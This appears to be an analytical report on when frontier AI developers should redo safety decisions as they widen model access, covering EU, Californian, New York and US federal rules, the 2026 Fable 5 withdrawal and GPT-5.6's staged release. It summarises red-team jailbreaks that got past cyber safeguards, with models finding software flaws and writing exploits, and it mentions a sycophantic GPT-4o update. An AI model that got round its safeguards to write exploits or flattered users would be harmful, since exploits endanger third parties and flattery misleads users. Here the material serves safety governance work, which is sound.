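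The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its powers, which include demanding documents, getting access to a model for testing and requiring a provider to reduce risks. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission intends to start with technical discussions with providers, which it also held before it had these powers. If a developer misjudged whether an expansion was material, the Commission would therefore probably question it before fining it.

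### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers must also use the report to summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

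Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. This distinction is similar to the one between partners and testers, which Anthropic's policy left unclear when the first outside organisations got Claude Mythos Preview. It is still arguable whether the exclusion covers a partner that tries a model on its own systems and then reports what it found.

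Under SB 53, a developer that gives a model to partners for their own work in March must issue a report that month. It doesn't need to issue another if it opens the unchanged model to paying customers in May and to everyone in July, because neither step involves a new or substantially modified model. The March report must also list the model's supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions. A later step could make that list out of date, but SB 53 has no specific rule for updating it.

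SB 53 can still affect later steps indirectly, because large developers must follow their own published frameworks. For example, if OpenAI gave Astra a significant new feature that made the old Safeguards Report inapplicable, failing to reassess could violate its own policy and therefore Californian law. Because a company that promises less has less to comply with, the law gives developers some reason to keep their reassessment triggers vague. SB 53 also leaves it to each large developer to explain how it decides that a modification is substantial.

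New York's RAISE Act leads to the same result when access expands and nothing else changes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it to resemble California's law, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. The amended act relies on disclosure. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a frontier model if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and this ban could have applied to a public release even if an earlier preview was safe.

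### The federal review window

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the partners who would get early access.

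The order's 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though press reports generally described it as coming before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 31 March and to the public in July, the government could have the model from 1 March, but the order has no further review period before July. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* interprets the order the same way, and points out that the public might wait much longer than 30 days because the partner stage comes in between.

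The order therefore covers a limited preview, which is the step that follows the review. But the order doesn't make the review compulsory. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

The table shows which steps count for an unchanged frontier model first released in the United States, assuming it is a covered model and its developer volunteers for review.

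| Step | EU: placing on the market | California: new report | Executive order: federal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| American partners start using the model in their work | No | Yes | Up to 30 days beforehand |
| The American public gets access | No | No | None specified |
| The first paying customers in the EU get access | Yes | No | None specified |
| Free users in the EU get access | No, but the model report may need an update | No | None specified |

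### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a different power to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak.

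At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Blocking access from other countries would not have been enough, because the ban also covered people such as a French engineer working in Boston. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

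Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique hadn't unlocked any of the abilities that made Mythos unusually dangerous.

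Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but an outside expert reached a similar conclusion. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported criticism from a broad group of cybersecurity experts. One of them, Alex Stamos of Stanford University, had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He said almost nobody in the industry thought the action had a factual basis.

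These comparisons are good evidence that this bypass added little danger, but weaker evidence about what else someone might get past the same safeguards. The government could reasonably have wanted to know whether a small failure three days after launch was a sign of a larger one. But it didn't publish that argument, and a ban based on nationality addressed that concern poorly, because an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The directive became a full withdrawal only because Anthropic couldn't check nationality.

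Anthropic restored access in stages, starting with the model that had fewer safeguards. On 26 June, the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments. Neither reason concerned the organisations or what Mythos 5 could do for them, although the government may have examined both in private.

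Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the controls ended on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic pulled the model. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic did describe new safety evidence for this step. It had trained another filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

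If the old safeguards were already that strong, the government needed a way to judge how much one failure mattered. Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use and how easily others can find them. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. A developer and a regulator could agree before launch on the score that would reopen a release decision.

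Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted this done under a statute, through a transparent process based on technical facts. It also promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Because the promise is for access "before broad release", it allows testing during a partner preview, whereas the executive order places the review before the preview.

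### GPT-5.6 and approval by customer

The government reviewed OpenAI's next model family, GPT-5.6, before the public got access. The family consists of Sol, the most capable model, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, had asked the company to start with a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

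A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Lutnick wanted all the relevant parts of the government to test and approve the model. The agencies were still designing the voluntary review process under the June order.

The preview began on 26 June with about 20 customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentioned only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation.

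If Altman's description was accurate, each additional customer expanded access and needed separate approval from outside the company. The models and their filters presumably changed little from one customer to the next, so each review could add information mainly about the customer. Officials might have checked, for example, a company's ownership, security or planned use of the model. They published no criteria, and OpenAI did not name the customers at launch.

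OpenAI complied with the process because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks, but it objected to the government's role. It wrote that government control of access kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad, and should not become the long-term default. OpenAI did not object to staging. It argued that tests can't capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as a reason for a phased release.

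Quartz (2026) pointed out that a government-curated access list went beyond the voluntary review in the June order. The order lets officials and developers choose early partners together, but only within a framework that developers join by choice. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but refusing would have been risky two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market.

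### Two determinations for one family of models

As a useful side effect of the restriction, OpenAI recorded separate safety decisions for the preview and the public release. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company determined that the safeguards were sufficient "for the preview period" and promised an updated card for general availability. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, the day of the public release, it determined that the safeguards were sufficient for general availability. The company recorded only one safety decision for Astra's launch two months later.

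| | Preview, 26 June | General availability, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 20 customers | The public |
| OpenAI's cyber risk level for the models | High | High |
| Share of high-risk cyber test cases that the monitors caught | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Success of the best universal jailbreak from automated attacks | 10%, then 0% after fixes | The same |
| Attacks on the safeguards by four private firms | Mentioned only in general terms | OpenAI fixed all findings before launch |
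| Attacks on the safeguards by the UK AI Security Institute | No results | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |

The results in the last row were new and unfavourable. The institute's testers often needed only hours to develop jailbreaks that worked for long tasks, such as finding flaws and writing exploits, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its full abilities. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

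OpenAI went ahead with the public release because it relies on several layers of protection. It reasons that an attacker needs many successful steps to cause severe harm, and that monitoring and account bans can interrupt them. It had also made Sol's cyber filters much more cautious, so they blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier models' filters. The testers also had advantages over real attackers, since they could read the safety monitor's reasoning and immediately see how the filters had classified each attempt. Still, the public card describes a decision to accept a known weakness, one that readers of the preview card could not have known about.

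OpenAI also narrowed one of its claims between the two cards. In the preview card's section on cyber safety training, it wrote that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. In the July card, it wrote that they were better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete, autonomous attacks on hardened targets. The July claim is more limited because many real targets are not hardened.

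The 20 customers probably contributed little of the evidence about misuse. OpenAI wanted to learn from them whether the safeguards got in the way of legitimate work, which trusted companies are well placed to judge. It relied on people it had asked to attack the model for evidence of how well the filters would hold up against criminals. The four private firms had started on 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview. Some of the case for the public release therefore came from work that would have gone ahead without a preview, though the extra two weeks gave testers more time to find problems and OpenAI more time to fix them.

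Outsiders know much less about the government's assessment. Quartz reported that CAISI evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman described a back-and-forth in which officials raised concerns for the company to resolve. Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* that Altman gave no details of the changes. The review may have made the public release safer if the changes improved the safeguards, but it may have done little more than delay the release if they mostly concerned which customers got access and when. Altman said he thought government testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick".

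The two cases are hard to reconcile. The government forced Fable 5 offline over a narrow bypass, although thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak. Less than a month later, it approved the public release of GPT-5.6 on the same day that OpenAI disclosed universal jailbreaks found within hours. The difference may have been justified. The model underlying Fable 5 may be more dangerous once someone gets past its filters, and the two companies' testers may have had different amounts of access and time. Officials may also have known things that neither company published. But without a published standard, a developer could not tell from these decisions what evidence it would need before widening access.

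## One decision, a decision at every step, or one plan with conditions

When and how developers should update a safety case after deployment still needs research, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). One simple answer is that they should decide again at every access expansion. The argument for it can be reconstructed in three premises:

1. A safeguards determination is a judgment that the protections are adequate for a particular deployment.
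2. Every access expansion changes some of the facts behind that judgment.
3. When the facts behind a judgment change, the developer must make the judgment again.

If all three are true, every expansion needs a new safety decision. Kembery and Reed come close to this conclusion when they ask developers to evaluate each kind of access for each group of users. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends releasing a model to trusted parties in stages, assessing the risk before "significant deployments" and being willing to hold the model back. It does not specify which deployments are significant.

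*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) supports a single decision for some models. Under its proposal, frontier AI rules would not need to further restrict the deployment of a model that is extremely unlikely to pose severe risks, even after people find better ways to fine-tune it or build it into larger systems. Models with some dangerous uses would need strong safeguards against those uses.

### Assessing the public release first

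A developer could object that a determination can cover more than the first users. Before giving ten partners a model in March, it could ask whether the safeguards would be adequate in July, with anonymous users, free accounts and every planned feature. If so, they should also be adequate for the partners, and the developer would have nothing left to decide in May or July.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. Before selling many kinds of device, a manufacturer must submit a notification called a 510(k), and the FDA clears the device if it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) explains that a manufacturer will likely need a new 510(k) to sell a prescription device over the counter, because ordinary buyers may need very different instructions than health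 professionals do. A change from over-the-counter to prescription use likely won't require one.

This is a good objection when a developer builds the safeguards for the public from the start, as OpenAI did with the filters for standard access to GPT-6 Astra. But public release isn't the worst case for every risk, because trusted partners may get a model with fewer restrictions or use it on more sensitive systems. The developer would have to find the worst case for each risk, and some of those cases would occur in the small early stages.

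The developer would also have to predict conditions months ahead. Engineers handle this kind of uncertainty with a margin of safety. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of fasteners on critical structures, where the safety factor may be four or more. If such a large margin is impractical, engineers can inspect the structure more often.

A developer could apply the same idea to user growth. Suppose it estimates that harm at the July launch will be a quarter of the most it would accept, and that harm grows in proportion to use. Use could then reach four times the forecast before harm exceeded that limit. With a margin of only 20%, the developer would need to check much more often.

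A rule that nobody gets a model until it is safe to release to everyone would prevent some useful previews. For example, the organisations that used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws would have had to wait.

### Checking a judgment instead of remaking it

Not every expansion changes something relevant. If a service with 20 million subscribers admits another 1,000, its safety report probably doesn't depend on the difference. But the developer can't know this without checking. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, warn that assumptions valid in one context may be invalid in another, and that the effect of a change may not be obvious. Engineers traditionally look for such effects by hand, checking whether the evidence still supports each claim and whether the argument still holds. Jaradat and Graydon propose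 a way to highlight some of the affected parts automatically.

An AI developer could do something similar by writing down which facts about access each safety claim depends on. The claim that reviewers see every flagged conversation within a day depends on the amount of traffic and the number of reviewers. The claim that a filter catches 95% of dangerous requests depends on the languages in the test. Launching in Brazil would then require checking the filter, while admitting 1,000 more subscribers probably wouldn't affect either claim.

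Even when a relevant fact changes, the developer may not have to repeat the full assessment. An engineer who has approved a bridge for 40-tonne lorries doesn't need to recalculate its strength when 20-tonne lorries replace 10-tonne ones. She only has to confirm that the new lorries are under the limit. Similarly, under METR's example framework, the developer runs lighter tests, which may be automated, when it plans to give new teams access to a model during development or give the model new tools. It doesn't have to run a full assessment each time.

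The difference in workload can be large. Suppose a full determination takes 60 weeks of specialists' time, a confirmation takes three working days, and a developer widens access 12 times in a year. Twelve full determinations would take 720 weeks, but one full determination and 11 confirmations would take about 67.

Constant updating also has practical problems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that a safety case based on live data can produce too much evidence to manage, and that developers lack common standards and reliable automation for revising the argument.

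A confirmation takes little work, but it is useful only if it can end in a refusal. When a manufacturer concludes that a changed device doesn't need a new 510(k), the FDA expects it to confirm that conclusion with routine testing and to reconsider if a result is unexpected. An AI developer could spend a day attacking the new product before launch and give the results to someone with the power to stop the launch.

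Given these objections, the argument still supports a check at every step, but not a full determination each time. In each check, someone who can refuse the expansion compares it with the assumptions behind the last full determination.

### How small steps add up

Many small expansions can add up to a very large one, so it matters which earlier number of users each expansion is compared with. Suppose a developer requires a new safety decision when its number of users grows more than tenfold. It starts with 50,000 users and doubles that number ten times, reaching 51.2 million, or 1,024 times as many. If each doubling is compared only with the previous step, none of them requires a new decision.

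If the developer compares each step with the one before, the growth is always twofold and the rule never applies. Suppose each user has one conversation a day and one conversation in a million causes serious harm. Cases of serious harm would rise from one every 20 days to about 51 a day without the developer making a new determination.

The result is different if the developer compares each step with its last full assessment. If each step multiplies the number of users by g, and the rule applies when growth exceeds a factor of T, the developer has to reassess before the first step k for which

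g^k > T.

Here g is 2 and T is 10. Three doublings multiply the number of users by 8 and four multiply it by 16, so the developer has to reassess before the fourth doubling, which brings the total to 800,000 users. That assessment becomes the new basis for comparison, so the next one comes before the eighth doubling, which brings the total to 12.8 million. The developer makes two new determinations during the ten steps.

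Short confirmations must not reset the comparison. If they did, growth would again appear to be twofold at every step.

The FDA uses the same principle for medical devices. A manufacturer may make several changes without a new 510(k), but it should compare each changed device with the one in its most recently cleared 510(k), not with the previous version. If the combined effect is large enough, it should submit a new 510(k). Otherwise, it must document the changes. It should also assess simultaneous changes separately and together. The same assessment would be useful for an AI developer that adds free users, a new country and a web browser in the same month, because changes that are safe alone might be unsafe in combination.

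OpenAI's rule already makes this kind of comparison with its old safety reports, though it sets no limit on growth.

Any numerical threshold is partly arbitrary, since tenfold growth isn't much more dangerous than 9.9-fold growth. A developer can make the threshold less arbitrary by basing it on the capacity of its safeguards. For example, if its reviewers can handle three times as many flagged conversations as they get now, the developer should check the review process before traffic triples.

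### What extra decisions do to incentives

If every step requires a long review, a developer has a reason to take fewer steps. At two weeks of review per expansion, a five-step rollout spends ten weeks in review, while a single public launch spends only two. The developer may therefore release the model to everyone at once and lose the benefits of staging. One remedy is to require more evidence for larger expansions of access. Going straight from ten partners to the public should require at least as much evidence as all the steps in between combined.

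If a review is due only at general availability, a developer might also delay it by never officially ending the preview. Defining deployment by who has access to the model, as the British parliamentarians asked Google to do, would make this harder.

Commercial pressure is harder to remove. Kembery and Reed note that a company may want to offer a kind of access because it attracts more paying customers, even if it also helps malicious users. This pressure probably grows during a rollout. By July, the company may have announced a date and signed contracts, so the people judging the safeguards know that a refusal would hurt the company. It would have been easier to set a strict standard in February, which is a good reason to set the conditions in advance.

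A company can also make its promises conditional, as OpenAI did in telling Plus subscribers when to expect deep research. A contract could include similar conditions, so the company doesn't have to choose between breaking a promise and releasing a product it thinks is unsafe.

Competitors affect the pace too. If a rival has already released an equally capable model without restrictions, restricting access may prevent less misuse. But this reasoning applies only to dangers that the rival's model also creates, so it doesn't justify skipping tests of a new app with children. A developer could plan to reassess the risks when a rival releases a model, without automatically moving to the next stage.

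### Writing the decision in advance

Kembery and Reed's proposed access policy would set some conditions in advance. The FDA can already make a legal determination in advance for medical devices that use AI. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), a manufacturer can get approval for future modifications as part of its application to sell the device.

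The manufacturer's plan describes the planned modifications, their benefits and risks, how the manufacturer will test them, and what counts as passing. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without applying again. A significant modification that the plan doesn't cover, or that fails the plan's tests, will likely need a new application first.

These plans are for changes to a device, but an AI developer could use the same structure for changes in who has access. The table gives an invented plan for releasing a model to partners in March, paying customers in May and everyone in July.

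| Stage | Evidence needed before it starts | Reasons to halt it |
|---|---|---|
| March: up to 10 vetted partners | The partners pass identity and security checks; staff show in a drill that they can cut off an account within an hour | Someone steals an account, or a partner uses the model for work outside the agreement |
| May: up to 2 million paying customers | Outside testers attack the public filters for four weeks, and the developer blocks every reliable jailbreak they find; reviewers can handle twice the expected number of flagged conversations | A reliable jailbreak stays open for 48 hours, or the review delay exceeds a day |
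| July: everyone | Testers repeat the attacks from free accounts and check how the app responds to teenagers; six weeks have passed since the May release | Either of the reasons for May, or too many harmful conversations with young users |

The evidence for May comes mainly from deliberate attacks, not from the partners' record. The company would need a new determination to admit 5 million paying customers in May, because that number would exceed the plan's limit.

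It should be easier to halt a stage than to restart it. The developer could let a safety officer outside the product team halt a stage without anyone else's approval, and allow only the people who made the original decision to change the conditions. The European Medicines Agency has similar rules for the first trials of a drug in humans. A trial plan may allow for a longer review if new data justify it, but shortening the review always requires a formal amendment. After a halt, the trial can restart without an amendment only if the review's conclusion falls entirely within conditions set beforehand.

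The plan also needs a way to take access back. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) calls for contingency plans because testing before release may not reveal that a model is very dangerous. The developer in this example could remove a tool, lower usage limits, return to vetted users or withdraw the model. It should practise each option and time it, since harm can continue until access changes.

Withdrawing access can hurt people who rely on it, and Kembery and Reed suggest looking for ways to reduce that burden. One way is to have an older model take over, as Claude Opus 4.8 does in Anthropic's apps when a filter blocks Fable 5. A less disruptive halt would also be easier to order. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so it should have its own full determination, even if the plan mentions it.

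The main weakness of an advance plan is that the developer writes it before learning anything from the early stages. A model can pass every test in the plan and still have a problem that nobody thought to test for, as happened with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The EMA recommends that a trial plan specify the minimum data for each decision, but that reviewers consider everything known by then. If the plan requires 48 hours of safety data and someone has a serious reaction after seven days, the reviewers can still consider that reaction.

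An AI developer should ask before each stage whether anything has happened that the plan didn't anticipate. Someone must be able to refuse the next stage for that reason, so even a plan approved in advance leaves a small decision to make at every step.

A developer could also write conditions that no model would fail, or weaken them when a model fails them. If it published the plan before the first stage, outsiders could notice either problem. They couldn't do that with Google's condition that Gemini 4 Argon had to be robust enough.

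### Clinical trials

Drug companies also test on small groups before larger ones. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a page on clinical research, Phase 1 trials have 20 to 100 participants, Phase 2 trials up to several hundred and Phase 3 trials 300 to 3,000. About 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25–30% from Phase 3, so about 6 or 7 in 100 pass all three.

Some of those drugs fail because they don't work, not because they are unsafe, but the figures still show that a trial can end a drug's development. If an AI developer has never stopped or delayed an expansion after a review, outsiders have reason to wonder whether its reviews could stop one.

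The plan for an early trial works much like an advance determination. EMA expects the plan to state the maximum exposure and the largest dose increase allowed from one group to the next. Normally one person in a group gets the drug first, and the researchers wait before giving it to the others. They also review the results from earlier groups before starting the next. In a trial with healthy volunteers, the stopping rules should cover a single serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or severe but non-serious reactions in two people in the same group.

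An outside regulator can also stop a trial, which the FDA's *IND Application Procedures* calls a clinical hold. The company can't resume until the FDA agrees, and the agency has to explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. The FDA might impose a hold if, for example, researchers plan to give all participants the drug at once despite a high potential for an unpredictable acute reaction. AI developers in the United States face no similar routine process, although the government did force Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

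Drug trials are a poor model for judging misuse. Participants don't try to make the drug more dangerous, so results from 3,000 patients are useful evidence about similar patients who take it later. Results from trusted partners who use an AI model are much weaker evidence of what criminals would do with it. Trial participants also agree to take the drug and bear most of the risk, while the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model.

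Steps in an AI rollout are also harder to measure. Researchers can limit a dose increase to a step from 10 to 20 milligrams, but no common unit exists for comparing adding a browser tool with launching in another country. Trials also take much longer. A Phase 3 trial lasts one to four years, while Google took 13 days to expand access to Argon from vetted defenders to paying customers.

### Gradual software releases

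Software companies work at a speed closer to that of AI developers. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time, then using the results to help decide whether to continue. Testing beforehand isn't enough because some bugs appear only in live use. Hilton (2017) writes in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* that Google's reliability engineers therefore assume every new release may contain bugs. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation app Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

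A single plan with conditions suits an expansion of AI access that only adds more users of the same kind. The developer could admit them in batches and have software pause the rollout if errors or review delays increase. A person would need to make a new decision only if the rollout paused or reached a limit in the plan.

The canary release method is less suitable when the new users differ from the earlier ones. In a canary release, engineers usually test a changed program on a small share of its normal traffic. In an access expansion, the developer may give an unchanged model to people unlike any of its previous users, so results from the first group may be a poor guide to results from the next.

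The harm may also be harder to detect and reverse. Software can count crashes automatically, but it may record an AI model's flattering answer as a success because the user liked it. If an update breaks a map app, engineers can usually restore the old version, but withdrawing an AI model won't take back a working exploit that an attacker has already used it to write.

### Five expansions under the three designs

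The table applies each design to an unchanged model. The first column shows what the developer's original assessment must already have covered, because the developer makes no further decision.

| Expansion | One decision before the first release | A decision at every step | One plan with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vetted partners | The vetting works for a group this large | Confirm that the vetting and account security are still adequate | Continue up to the maximum number if new partners pass the same checks |
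| Paid to free | The safeguards work against hostile users with free accounts, and the product is safe for younger users | Test ban evasion, child safety and review capacity | Continue if the product passes those tests at the expected level of traffic |
| API to consumer app | The finished app, including its standing instructions, is safe in long conversations | Reuse the capability results and test what the app adds | Continue if the app passes the planned tests; reassess if it gains an unplanned feature |
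| New region | The filters and identity checks work with local languages and documents | Check the safeguards and local legal duties | Continue if the filters meet the set standard in the main local languages and the legal work is complete |
| New tools | The developer foresaw the tools and tested what the model can do with them | Make a new determination about the actions they allow, reusing other results | Continue only if the plan names the tools and the model passes their tests; otherwise make a new determination |

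A single decision takes the developer the least work, but it works only if the original assessment accurately covered the later users and products. Accurate coverage is easiest when the expansion adds more partners who have been vetted, if the developer has planned for the larger number. It is hardest when the expansion adds new tools, because they may not exist when the developer makes the decision.

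Deciding at every step and following one plan with conditions often require the same tests. They differ mainly in when the developer decides what counts as passing. Setting the standard in advance makes commercial pressure less likely to weaken it, while setting it at each expansion lets the developer use newer evidence about the model and its users. A developer could get most of both advantages by setting minimum conditions in advance and letting reviewers make them stricter, but not weaker, as they learn more.
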